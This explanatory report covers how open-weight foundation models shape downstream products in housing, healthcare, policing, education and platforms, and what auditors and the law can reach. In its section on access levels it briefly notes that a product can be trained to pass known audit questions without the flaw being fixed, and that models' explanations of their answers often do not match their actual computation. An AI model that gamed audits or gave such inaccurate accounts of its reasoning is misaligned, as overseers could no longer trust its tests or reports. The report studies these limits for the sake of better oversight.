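# Inspecting how a foundation model shapes the high-stakes systems built on it

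## The parts of a downstream system and the case for open weights

A foundation model is a general AI model that one organization trains on broad data and other organizations adapt to many uses. Hospitals, schools, landlords, police forces and online platforms now use products built on such models, and the output can affect a person's medical treatment, housing or liberty. The company selling the product often had no part in training the underlying model. If the product treats someone unfairly, the cause may be the foundation model, something the seller added, or how the customer used the output.

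Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that, with the model's code, determine how it responds to an input. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it and study its internal workings, even if the training data and training code stay secret. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own or a partner's servers, so outsiders can only send inputs and receive outputs. Regulators, researchers, civil rights groups and the product's own engineers can therefore learn more about a product built on an open-weight model, though how much more depends on which part of the product they want to examine.

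### One application, step by step

In an invented example, a company builds and sells a tenant-screening product based on an open-weight model with 9 billion weights. The company is the vendor. The model is the product's base model, meaning the foundation model a vendor starts from, whether or not its developer had already trained it to follow instructions. Everything the vendor adds to the base model is adaptation, which here consists of further training on past tenancies, written instructions, a search tool for court records and a rule that turns the model's output into a score. The landlord who uses the product is the deployer. The downstream system is all of this in use, including the landlord's decision.

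Someone who earns $4,200 a month applies for an apartment that rents for $1,500. The search tool looks up the applicant's name in court databases and returns two records: an eviction case from 2021 that the court dismissed, and a debt judgment against a different person with a similar name. The vendor's software creates the model's input by placing both records and the application form below its standing instructions, which are to answer only "yes" or "no" to whether this applicant is likely to pay the rent in full.

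The model's code splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. At the end stands a number, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The vendor's software takes the logits for "yes" and "no" and converts them into a probability:

p(yes) = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

With logits of 2.0 and 1.2, the probability is 0.69, and the software reports a score of 69 out of 100. The vendor's rule labels any score under 70 "high risk". The landlord sees the label and chooses someone else. If the search tool had left out the stranger's debt, the gap between the logits might have been 1.1 instead of 0.8, which gives a score of 75 and no label.

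LinkedIn engineers have tried taking a score from a logit. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes an experimental system that asked a language model "Will the member click on this post?" and treated the logit for "Yes" as the predicted chance of a click.

The rejection in the example has several possible causes. The base model may associate any eviction case, even a dismissed one, with unpaid rent. The vendor's training may have strengthened or created that association. The search tool certainly made a mistake, and the cutoff at 70 turned a small difference into a label. The landlord could have opened the court record but did not.

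### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A file of 9 billion weights takes up about 18 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, small enough for a laptop's drive. The weights are the same for every applicant, but the activations, the internal numbers the model computes while it processes an input, differ. Each layer computes its activations by combining the numbers from the layer before with its own weights. Someone who has the weights can record the activations for a particular applicant, alter some of them and see how the logits change.

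Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves. Suppose the vendor has 50,000 records of past tenancies, each marked with whether the tenant paid. The training software runs a record through the model, checks how much probability the model gave to the correct answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. It determines the direction of the adjustment from the gradient, which measures how much the result would shift if each weight changed slightly. After many thousands of adjustments, the vendor has a fine-tuned model with the same structure as the base model but different weights.

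Many vendors use a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. For a block of weights W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers, the vendor trains two thin blocks B and A and uses W + BA in place of W. If the thin blocks are 16 numbers wide, together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1 percent as many as W. The vendor's entire contribution to the model's weights may then be a small separate file. That file is usually private, so the public can download only the original model's weights.

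### Levels of access

What an inspector can learn depends on what they can access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sets out the levels of access that the table below applies to the screening product.

| Level of access | What it allows | In the screening product |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sending inputs and seeing outputs | Submitting applications and recording scores |
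| Grey-box | Seeing some internal information, such as output probabilities | Seeing the logits behind a score |
| De facto white-box | Running any analysis on the model without being able to copy its weights | Running tests on the vendor's own servers |
| White-box | Reading and changing weights and activations, computing gradients, fine-tuning | Holding a copy of the vendor's fine-tuned model |
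| Outside-the-box | Seeing training data, code, documentation, deployment details and internal test results | Reading the tenancy records, the instructions and the vendor's own error reports |

The last row is separate from the ladder above it because even a person with the full weights cannot look up what was in the training data, and having all the documents does not let anyone run tests without the model.

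As of January 2024, publicly known outside audits of the leading proprietary models had relied on black-box access and a little documentation. Casper and colleagues argue that this is too little for a rigorous audit. There are too many possible inputs to try them all, so an auditor must guess which ones matter, and a finite set of queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out. An auditor who submits 2,000 applications to the screening product and finds no unfair difference has learned only about those applications and others much like them. A vendor who knows the auditor's questions in advance can also train the product to do well on them without fixing the flaw.

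Casper and colleagues' argument about components matters most for attribution. Engineers usually trace a fault by studying a system's parts separately, but an auditor with black-box access cannot even tell what the parts are. Casper and colleagues give the example of a filter on a system's inputs or outputs, which an auditor cannot study apart from the model behind it. In the screening product, an auditor may see a score fall by six points when a court record is present and have no way to tell whether the search tool, the base model, the fine-tuning or the scoring rule caused the drop. Asking the model to explain the score is a poor substitute, because language models' explanations of their answers tend not to match the computation that produced the answers.

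An auditor with white-box access can use gradients to search for inputs that make the system fail, examine what information the activations contain, and fine-tune the model to check for dormant unwanted behavior. To illustrate the use of activations, Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot flatters users by shifting its answers to suit their politics. If no classifier can recover a user's politics from the activations, that is stronger evidence against the problem than any number of conversations in which the chatbot shows no such shift.

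Casper and colleagues' evidence is strongest for attacks, where gradients plainly help, and weaker for interpreting activations, where they describe the methods as imperfect and still under development. Google, lobbying the European Union over its AI Act in 2021, maintained that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but it is reasonable for some purposes. A paired test, which gives a system two cases that differ only in one attribute such as race, needs no inside access, and a consistent gap in the scores is evidence of unequal treatment whatever the mechanism. The case for deeper access is much stronger when the inspector wants to know why the gap exists, or wants assurance that there is none.

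Casper and colleagues have in mind white-box access to the system under audit. Published weights give white-box access to only one component of a system built on them. An inspector who downloads the screening product's base model may still have only black-box access to the product, or none, and may have no training records for either model.

### The NTIA's request and report

The US government was early to express the hope that open weights would help with this problem. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to consult the public about foundation models with widely available weights. On February 26, 2024, the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) issued its request for comment in the Federal Register, titled *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*.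 The agency wrote that companies can readily tailor open models to particular jobs, and that such models could "possibly make it easier for system developers to scrutinize the role foundation models play" within a bigger product. It considered this important for systems that affect rights and safety, such as those in healthcare, education, housing, criminal justice and online platforms.

The sentence is narrower than later readers might want. It concerns system developers, which in the screening example means the vendor. The vendor already has the fine-tuned weights, the instructions and the logs, and with a closed base model would lack only access to that model's internals. An outside auditor starts with none of these. The supporting footnote does little to extend the claim to auditors. It cites a draft White House memorandum on government use of AI and a paper on adapting a foundation model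 to estimate depth in endoscopic surgery, which illustrates adaptation more than scrutiny.

NTIA received 332 comments and published its conclusions that July in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It found that open weights "significantly" enhance the ability to test for bias and discrimination because many more researchers can look for them, and it linked this to a long practice of collaborative testing among civil rights groups. For audits in general, it judged access to weights "necessary for most useful testing of foundation models" but not enough for more exhaustive work, which also requires data and source code. It also saw a benefit for vendors. A company that fine-tunes a model into an online therapy chatbot, for example, can add filters for harmful mental health content that a general developer might never have considered.

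The agency also worried about this freedom. A vendor can fine-tune away any training that the base model's developer did to prevent biased answers. Vendors can also build open models into systems that affect people's rights "with little oversight and no means of monitoring their impact". A developer that has released the weights can't see how vendors use the model or cut off their access, as it could if it sold access through its own servers.

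These findings are compatible because the benefit is mostly for testing foundation models, while the danger arises in the products made from them. NTIA itself observed that a company can turn an open base model into a closed consumer product. A researcher who then tests the published model for bias is testing it with its safeguards in place, but the product's users may have a version that has lost them. Testing the base model is still useful because it provides a baseline for the product, though comparing the two requires some access to the product.

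NTIA did not claim to know how large either effect is. Customers can also fine-tune some closed models through the developers' servers, and the agency thought more research was needed to tell whether openness substantially changes the risk of discrimination. Overall, it concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights or promising never to restrict them. It recommended that the government encourage audits and disclosure, require them if appropriate, and support research into downstream uses. It also noted that US civil rights law applies equally to companies that build on open and closed models, though what a vendor must disclose about its product is a separate question that varies by sector.

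The report uses the executive order's definition, which covers models with at least tens of billions of weights. NTIA acknowledged that this excludes many capable open models with fewer than 10 billion. The invented screening product and the real model nearest to it would also be too small. The agency's reasoning about bias does not depend on size, but anyone who cites the report on a small model is applying it beyond its scope.

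### Foundation models in five sectors

**Housing.** The closest real parallel to the invented product comes from Checkr, a US company that runs background checks. In Rubrik's *Fine-Tuned SLMs Help Checkr Optimize Background Checks* (2024), a Checkr engineer describes sorting criminal and other records into categories so that employers can apply their hiring rules. A simple statistical model handled 98 percent of the data. The remaining 2 percent was messy text that had to be sorted into 230 categories. OpenAI's closed GPT-4 sorted about 82 percent of these hard cases correctly. The engineer had 150,000 training examples, and a privately fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, whose base anyone can download, reached 90 percent at a fifth of the running cost. The small open model was the better commercial choice, but it still misclassified one in ten of the hard records.

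That account concerns employment, but Checkr also screens tenants. *Smart, Modern Tenant Screening* describes a single report for landlords on an applicant's credit, income, evictions and criminal history. The landlord then chooses the tenant. Checkr also advertises an AI classifier of criminal charges as part of a platform used for tenant checks, but names no base model for it. A tenant therefore does not know whether a descendant of Llama 3 plays any part in their report today. An inspector would need a provenance test, which checks whether one model was derived from another, before they could make use of the published Llama weights.

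**Healthcare.** Google released MedGemma 2 on December 3, 2026. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) presents it as an open model that developers can use to build clinical tools, and *Google deepens clinical AI push with new open model for developers* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Google trained it to process electronic health records and medical literature. Google adapted MedGemma 2 from Gemma 4, its general open-weight model, so both models beneath a clinical tool built on it are named and open. According to *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026), the larger version has 25.2 billion weights, uses 3.8 billion of them for any one token, and is meant for hospital servers, while the smaller one runs on phones and laptops. *MedGemma 2* (Redacción Médica, 2026) reports that the smaller version answers 82.3 percent of questions correctly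 on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, up from 69.1 percent for its predecessor.

MedGemma 2 is a starting point for products and is not yet evidence that any product built on it is used on patients. A hospital tool built on it would have gone through three stages of training: Google's general training, Google's medical training and the vendor's own. *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes the same arrangement for the first version, which Google built on Gemma 3, aiming to keep that model's general abilities. Unwanted behavior in the hospital tool could come from any of the three stages, and an inspector could examine the first two directly.

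**Criminal justice.** Axon sells police forces Draft One, which drafts reports from body-camera recordings. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) explains that the software transcribes the audio, the officer enters the type of incident and the severity of the charge, and the tool generates a narrative for the officer to correct and sign. The guide introduces the technology by stating that Draft One "uses AI to generate narratives". An Axon product page identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Westword (2025), a Denver newspaper, reported GPT-4o instead, which may just reflect an upgrade. Microsoft's *Axon enhances public safety and cuts report-writing time in half* (2024) credits Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. Both GPT models are closed, so a defense lawyer who wondered how the model affects the wording of reports could not download either.

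**Online platforms.** *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025) describes how LinkedIn engineers fine-tuned Llama 3, Meta's open-weight language model, on records of members' engagement to pick candidate posts for the feed. Ranking the candidates is a separate step. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* describes an attempt to use a pre-trained language model for that step too, by predicting clicks, but the model never outperformed the existing system with live users. It did well on posts from outside a member's network but badly on posts from within it, because the engineers found it hard to express the strength of a relationship in text. A general model's influence on a platform may therefore be limited to one stage of a longer process.

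**Education.** Khan Academy, a US non-profit, announced its tutoring assistant Khanmigo in March 2023 and said it was built on OpenAI's GPT-4, a closed model. Khanmigo may now use a different model. Tutoring students also has lower stakes than grading or admitting them.

### Three questions for an inspection

An inspector of the screening product may want to know what the base model does, which is the easiest thing to find out if the weights are published. The inspector downloads the model, gives it court records and applications, and measures how its answers change when a case is marked as dismissed or an applicant's name suggests a different race. The results hold for the base model under the inspector's instructions, which probably differ from the vendor's.

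The inspector has to test the whole product, with its search tool, fine-tuned weights and scoring rule in place, to learn what it does. The inspector can do this even if the base model is closed, and published weights would not help. If the test finds unequal scores, that result applies to the whole system, and it may be all a rejected applicant needs.

It is harder to determine how much of the product's behavior is due to the base model, and answering the other two questions does not settle it. Suppose the base model counts a dismissed eviction case against an applicant, and the finished product does too. The effect may be inherited, meaning that it was present in the base model and survived adaptation. But the vendor might also have instructed the model to count every court filing, in which case the product would penalize dismissed cases with any base model. If the base model ignores dismissed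 cases and the product penalizes them, the effect is induced, meaning that it appears only after adaptation. A vendor may also have corrected a fault in the base model, so that a test of the published weights finds a bias that never affects applicants. To tell these situations apart, someone has to run the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same applications, with the same instructions and court records, and compare the scores. The vendor has everything needed to do this, but an outside inspector with the published weights lacks the fine-tuned model.

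## What the law obliges vendors to disclose, sector by sector

An outside inspector who has the base model's published weights but not the vendor's fine-tuned model can start by asking for documents. Most disclosure rules focus on the finished product, so a hospital or a regulator may be entitled to learn what a tool is for and how well it performs. Few rules require the vendor to name the base model, and the power to run tests belongs mostly to regulators, appointed auditors and people who sue.

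### Healthcare in the United States

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, certifies electronic health records software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. In a 2021 survey cited by the office (ASTP/ONC, 2025), 96 percent of hospitals and 78 percent of physicians reported having certified software. A condition of certification therefore affects the software that most hospitals and physicians use.

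ONC used this leverage in a January 2024 rule, HTI-1. Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, called source attributes. A tool counts as predictive if it learns relationships from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data Technology and Interoperability Focuses on AI* concluded that large language models would probably count as predictive tools when developers of certified software supply them to support decisions.

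| Subject | Number of attributes | What the developer discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and output | 4 | Who built the tool, who paid for it, what it produces and in what form |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients, users and role in the decision |
| Cautions | 2 | Uses to avoid; known risks and limits |
| Development | 4 | Whom the training data included, how representative and relevant they were, and whether traits such as race are inputs |
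| Fairness | 2 | How the developer tried to make the output fair and reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Where, by whom, on whom and how someone tested the tool on outside data |
| Performance | 5 | Accuracy and fairness on the developer's data and on outside data; studies of patient outcomes |
| Monitoring | 4 | How often the developer checks accuracy and fairness, and results on local data |
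| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects faults |

None of the 31 entries is the name of the base model. The first group identifies the company that built the tool, which may not be the company that trained the base model. A hospital using a tool built on MedGemma 2, Google's open medical model, could read all 31 entries without learning that Google was involved. The developer could also mark some entries, including those on external validation, as unavailable. According to ONC's guide to the requirement, *Decision Support Interventions*, a developer had to provide the information for any predictive tool it supplied as part of a certified product, even if another company had built the tool. A hospital that bought a tool separately was not entitled to this information.

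The requirement is about to end. On October 26, 2026, ONC released a final rule, HTI-5, that cuts 14 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists the paragraphs deleted from the decision-support criterion, which include the source attributes and a separate duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The official text, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), sets the main effective date at 60 days after publication. The blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) gives that date as December 28. In early December, a hospital can still ask for the attributes under the old rule, but only for a few more weeks.

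ONC gave its fullest reasons in the proposed rule of December 2025. Developers had told the office that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information during care. ONC wrote that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had looked at a source attribute since the start of 2025, or that the requirement had led any hospital to drop a poor algorithm. In 2024 it had estimated that better choices of sepsis tools alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it now believed that these benefits were not appearing. It also agreed with developers that the rule burdened makers of certified software but not competing AI companies, and it cited a January 2025 executive order on removing barriers to American AI. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of the final rule, ONC added that algorithm safety is a matter for the Food and Drug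 Administration (FDA) and the federal anti-discrimination rule.

The California Department of Justice (2026) responded to the proposal with findings from its own inquiry into hospital algorithms, which began in August 2022. The inquiry found that many hospitals relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were unbiased and generally had little insight into how the vendors built them. The department also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90 percent of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. It argued that ONC should improve the disclosures if they were hard to use. It answered the complaint about unequal treatment by saying that certification sets a standard for the whole industry, which ONC should not lower to match companies it cannot regulate.

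Neither side had good evidence about whether the disclosures worked. ONC had less than a year of experience with them when it proposed removing them, and a lack of public reports is weak evidence about what hospital committees read in private. California's evidence shows that hospitals want information, but its inquiry began more than two years before the attributes became available, and a survey of an AI coalition's members is not evidence that anyone used the attributes. The critics have a better argument about who reads the disclosures. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public commenters opposed the removal, some because the real readers are hospital purchasing, governance and safety teams. What clinicians do at the bedside is little guide to what those teams do.

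Some groups that ONC might have expected to welcome a lighter rule opposed removing the AI disclosures. TechTarget reports that the American Hospital Association disagreed with the removal, although it supported cutting duplicative criteria. The American College of Physicians warned in ACP (2026) that a lack of clarity could undermine clinicians' trust and raise liability costs. It suggested a risk-based framework if ONC found that the current one needed refinement. The final rule removed 14 criteria, fewer than the 34 that the California Department of Justice counted in the proposal, but ONC still deleted the AI disclosures when it revised the decision-support criterion.

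#### The anti-discrimination duty

The anti-discrimination rule that ONC pointed to is 45 CFR 92.210, which implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It bars hospitals, clinics and insurers that receive federal health funding from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", which include AI and simpler methods such as flowcharts. Since May 2025, these organizations have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

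This rule places the duty on the hospital and does not require the vendor to disclose anything, although the California Department of Justice pointed out that a hospital will struggle to comply if it cannot learn a tool's inputs. The duty also suits older tools better than language models. A hospital can check a conventional risk score's list of input variables for race, but a language model processes clinical notes, which may mention a patient's race, first language or neighborhood even if nobody chose these as inputs. The general ban on discrimination still covers such a tool, but a hospital that checks only the named inputs could miss discrimination arising from the notes.

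Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and require them again at each model update. Hospitals could also require the base model's name and version, which the federal list never included. Many decision-support tools also fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, so a contract may be the only way to get this information.

Public-records law can bring to light information about a vendor that works for the government. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for records of a Medicare pilot in which AI vendors help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Drawing on those records, Nonalgorithmic reports that Medicare sent compliance demands to four of its six vendors in the first three months. In Texas, the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84 percent after human review, so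 reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. These figures are useful evidence about the whole system, but they do not show whether the errors came from a base model, the vendor's adaptation or Medicare's coverage rules.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts separate duties on the company that trains a general-purpose model and the company that builds a product with it. Since August 2, 2025, Article 53 has required model developers to do four things:

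- keep a technical file for regulators
- give information to companies that want to build on the model
- adopt a policy on copyright
- publish a summary of the training content

Developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply with the EU AI Act's disclosure duties. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026.

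Annex XII of the act lists the minimum information a vendor must receive. It covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, license and the technical means of integration. It also covers the type and origin of the training data and how the developer selected and cleaned them. The list omits test results, which go into the file for regulators along with the developer's methods for detecting bias in its data. A vendor might therefore not see the results of the developer's own bias tests.

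#### The open-source exemption

Article 53 exempts developers of some open models from having to keep the file for regulators and give vendors information. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source license that lets anyone use, modify and distribute it. The developer must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

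A model needs more than published weights to qualify for the open-source exemption. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission said that a license is not open-source if it limits use to research or requires large companies to get separate permission. Meta's license for Llama 3 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get such permission. On that reading, Meta must give vendors the Annex XII information, but not until August 2027, because it released the model in 2024.

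When a model does qualify for the exemption, vendors lose less information than the exemption suggests. Anyone who has downloaded the model can read the number of weights, the architecture and the formats from its files, and the license comes with it. The developer must still publish a summary of the training content. But the vendor may not get an account of how the developer cleaned and filtered the data, and the developer may have no legal duty to keep the documents current. On these points, a vendor building on an exempt model can have less documentation than one building on a closed model, but it has the weights, so it can measure how the model treats a dismissed eviction case without relying on anyone's description.

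Regulators lose more from the exemption, because the developer of an exempt model need not keep the technical file, which would have contained the model's evaluation results. The Commission can still demand information from the developer and, if the answers are insufficient, can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do it. It can run many of those tests on the public weights without asking anyone, but it cannot reconstruct the developer's private test results from the weights.

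#### Vendors and their suppliers

A vendor's own duties depend on whether its product is high-risk, a category that covers two groups of systems. Annex III of the act lists sensitive uses, and the act also covers AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under other EU laws. The five sectors fare differently:

- **Healthcare.** AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment. Annex III adds emergency patient triage and public decisions on access to healthcare.
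- **Education.** Annex III covers admissions, grading, placement and the detection of cheating. A tutoring assistant that does none of these is probably outside it.
- **Criminal justice.** Annex III covers specified uses, among them assessing the reliability of evidence, predicting reoffending and helping judges to interpret facts and law. Software that only drafts police reports is not named.
- **Housing.** Private tenant screening is not named either. Annex III does cover the evaluation of a person's creditworthiness, and the act's preamble mentions access to housing as a reason. A score for how likely an applicant is to pay rent could fall under it, but the text does not settle the point.
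- **Online platforms.** Ranking a social media feed is not high-risk in itself, although systems intended to influence elections are.

A vendor of a high-risk system must keep a technical file. Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires the file to describe any pre-trained systems from third parties and how the vendor used or modified them. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring vendors to name the base model. The file goes to regulators and, for some products, to outside assessors. The deployer receives instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and limits but need not name the base model. A person affected by a decision can, for most uses listed in Annex III, ask the deployer to explain the system's role in it, but cannot ask for the technical file.

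Article 25 is meant to help the vendor fill in that file. The vendor of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a component for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. An open model's developer may therefore be exempt from having to document the model for vendors under Article 53 but still owe a vendor help under Article 25. The act doesn't specify how this works when a vendor downloads a model and never contacts its developer. A public license is a written agreement of a kind, but it rarely promises any help. A vendor that pays for access to a closed model can at least negotiate its contract.

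Article 25 can also turn a customer into a vendor. If a school uses a general chatbot to grade exams, the school becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider must then cooperate, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use. Ordinary fine-tuning seldom makes a vendor responsible for the general model. The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as the developer of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Fine-tuning on the tenant-screening company's 50,000 records would take far less.

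The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for the Annex III uses, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the agreed date is August 2, 2028. Once the duties apply, national regulators will be able to demand the vendor's file and training data, and under stricter conditions its source code. Bodies that protect fundamental rights will be able to ask those regulators to organize tests if the documents are not enough. Outside researchers and civil rights groups will have none of these powers.

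### Online platforms under the Digital Services Act

For the largest platforms, the EU's Digital Services Act provides access that the AI Act does not. It covers every platform or search engine that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. LinkedIn is one of them, so the Digital Services Act applies to its feed, and LinkedIn engineers have described fine-tuning Llama 3 to find candidate posts for that feed.

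Article 37 requires these companies to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the act, including the duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as harm to fundamental rights, elections or minors. The company must answer the auditor's questions and provide access to all relevant data and premises. The Commission's detailed rules for these audits allow the auditor to run experiments on algorithmic systems. The company later publishes the report, but may remove confidential information first.

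A thorough audit could still leave out the base model. The auditor has to judge whether LinkedIn properly assessed the risks of its recommendation system, and can do so without finding out whether a pattern in the feed came from Llama 3 or from LinkedIn's training on members' behavior. The platform also chooses and pays its auditor, although the act bars auditors who have recently sold it related services.

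Under Article 40, regulators can obtain data and require a platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms, which gives them grounds to ask about a base model. Researchers can apply to a national regulator for access to internal data. The regulator checks that they belong to a research organization, are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure, and that their project concerns systemic risks in the EU. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a request for the data, and the platform can ask for changes to protect security or trade secrets. Researchers have been able to use this procedure since October 29, 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect.

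The article grants access to data and does not mention model weights. A researcher might obtain records of what the feed recommended to different groups of members and use them to study the whole system. It is uncertain whether a regulator would approve a request for LinkedIn's fine-tuned weights. Researchers can also collect publicly accessible data from platforms under a simpler procedure. The Commission enforced that right in December 2025, when it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for violations that included obstructing researchers' access to such data.

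### Housing in the United States and the SafeRent case

No US federal law requires the vendor of a tenant-screening product to name its base model. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers companies that compile reports on people for landlords, does give rejected applicants some rights. If a report contributed to the rejection, the landlord must tell the applicant so and name the company that supplied it. The applicant can then obtain the information in the file and dispute any errors. In the invented example, the applicant would discover the stranger's debt judgment. But the act does not generally entitle applicants to see risk scores in their file, and it gives them no right to see the model's instructions or weights.

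Civil rights law can force vendors to disclose more once someone sues. Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, applied for an apartment in Massachusetts in 2021. SafeRent, a screening company, gave her a score of 324 and recommended that the landlord decline. Its 11-page report did not explain how it had calculated the score. In 2022 Louis and others sued in federal court. They had not seen the scoring model, but they argued that SafeRent relied on credit history and debts unrelated to rent while ignoring that a voucher pays much of the rent, and that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage.

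SafeRent argued that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to a company that only scores applicants and leaves the decision to landlords. In July 2023 the judge disagreed and let the discrimination claim proceed. A vendor whose product is built on a foundation model can therefore be a defendant, and would then have to answer the plaintiffs' requests for evidence.

Those requests are called discovery. Under the federal rules a party can demand relevant documents and data in proportion to the needs of the case, and can "inspect, copy, test, or sample" them. Plaintiffs suing the vendor of the invented screening product could ask for the base model's name, the fine-tuned weights, the instructions, the training records and the logs of past applicants. They could also ask to run their own test cases. Their expert could download an open base model and compare it with the fine-tuned version, but if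 the base model were closed, they would probably have to subpoena its developer as well. A judge can narrow any of these requests or keep the results confidential, often to protect trade secrets.

Discovery is therefore the strongest tool available to private parties in the United States, but it is slow and seldom informs the public. SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing, and the court approved the settlement in November 2024. The company agreed that for five years it would not score applicants with vouchers unless an outside organization had validated the score. But the settlement left no public finding on how the score treated race. The case also did not involve a known foundation model, so no court had to consider whether a bias came from a base model or from the vendor.

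The Fair Housing Act lets private plaintiffs challenge a practice that has an unjustified unequal effect, even if nobody intended that effect. Federal agencies can bring such cases too, but an April 2025 executive order directed them to give these cases low priority. Tenants and civil rights groups may now have to bring more of them themselves.

### Education and criminal justice in the United States

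Students have fewer options. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans racial discrimination in schools that receive federal money, but since the Supreme Court's 2001 decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval*, private plaintiffs can sue under it only for intentional discrimination. Racial disparities in an AI grading tool's scores might not be enough for their case to reach discovery. The Department of Education can demand a school's records without a lawsuit. A federal privacy law also lets parents and older students inspect the student's education records, which may show an AI tool's score or comments but not the model behind them.

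A criminal defendant has a stronger claim, because prosecutors must hand over evidence favorable to the defense. Courts differ on how far this extends to software. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court, in *State v. Loomis*, let a judge consider a risk score whose calculation the vendor kept secret, if the judge received written warnings about its limits. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court, in *State v. Arteaga*, held that a defendant was entitled to information on the facial recognition system that helped identify him, including how it worked and its error rates. Neither case concerned a language model, but the reasoning in *Arteaga* could help a defense lawyer who wants to know how a tool such as Draft One produced a police report.

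Since January 2026, California has required police agencies to state in a police report that an officer used AI to write it, identify the specific program, and keep the first AI draft. A report written with Draft One can apparently name only Draft One and not the OpenAI model behind it. Comparing the saved draft with the signed report still helps separate the software's wording from the officer's.

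### State AI laws

Several states have passed AI laws that apply across sectors. Colorado's 2024 law was the broadest. It would have required developers of systems used in housing, education, healthcare and other important decisions to tell deployers about their training data, known limits and tests for discrimination. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will still have to tell deployers about intended uses, categories of training data and known limits.

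Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI for public use to post a summary of their training data. The law also covers companies that substantially modify a model, including by fine-tuning, so a vendor may have to describe the data it added. It is less clear whether a product sold only to landlords is for public use. By January 1, 2027, privacy regulations will also require many California businesses to tell people how automated technology contributed to decisions on matters such as housing or school enrollment. Since January 2026, the Texas attorney general has been able to demand a description of a system's training data, performance and limits while investigating a complaint.

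None of these laws expressly requires the vendor to name the base model or gives outsiders a right to test the product. They may also change. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

Most of these laws do not require vendors to name the foundation model behind a product, but an open model's license sometimes does. Meta's license for Llama 3 requires companies that offer a product using the model to display the words "Built with Meta Llama 3" on a related website, in the interface or in the documentation. Only Meta can enforce that term, but an inspector who finds the notice learns which model the product uses.

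### Comparison of the rules

| Rule | Who receives what | Must the base model be named? | Right to test | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTI-1, US healthcare | Users of certified records software: 31 attributes of each predictive tool | No | None | Ends December 28, 2026 |
| 45 CFR 92.210, US healthcare | Nobody; the hospital must look for risky tools itself | No | None | In force |
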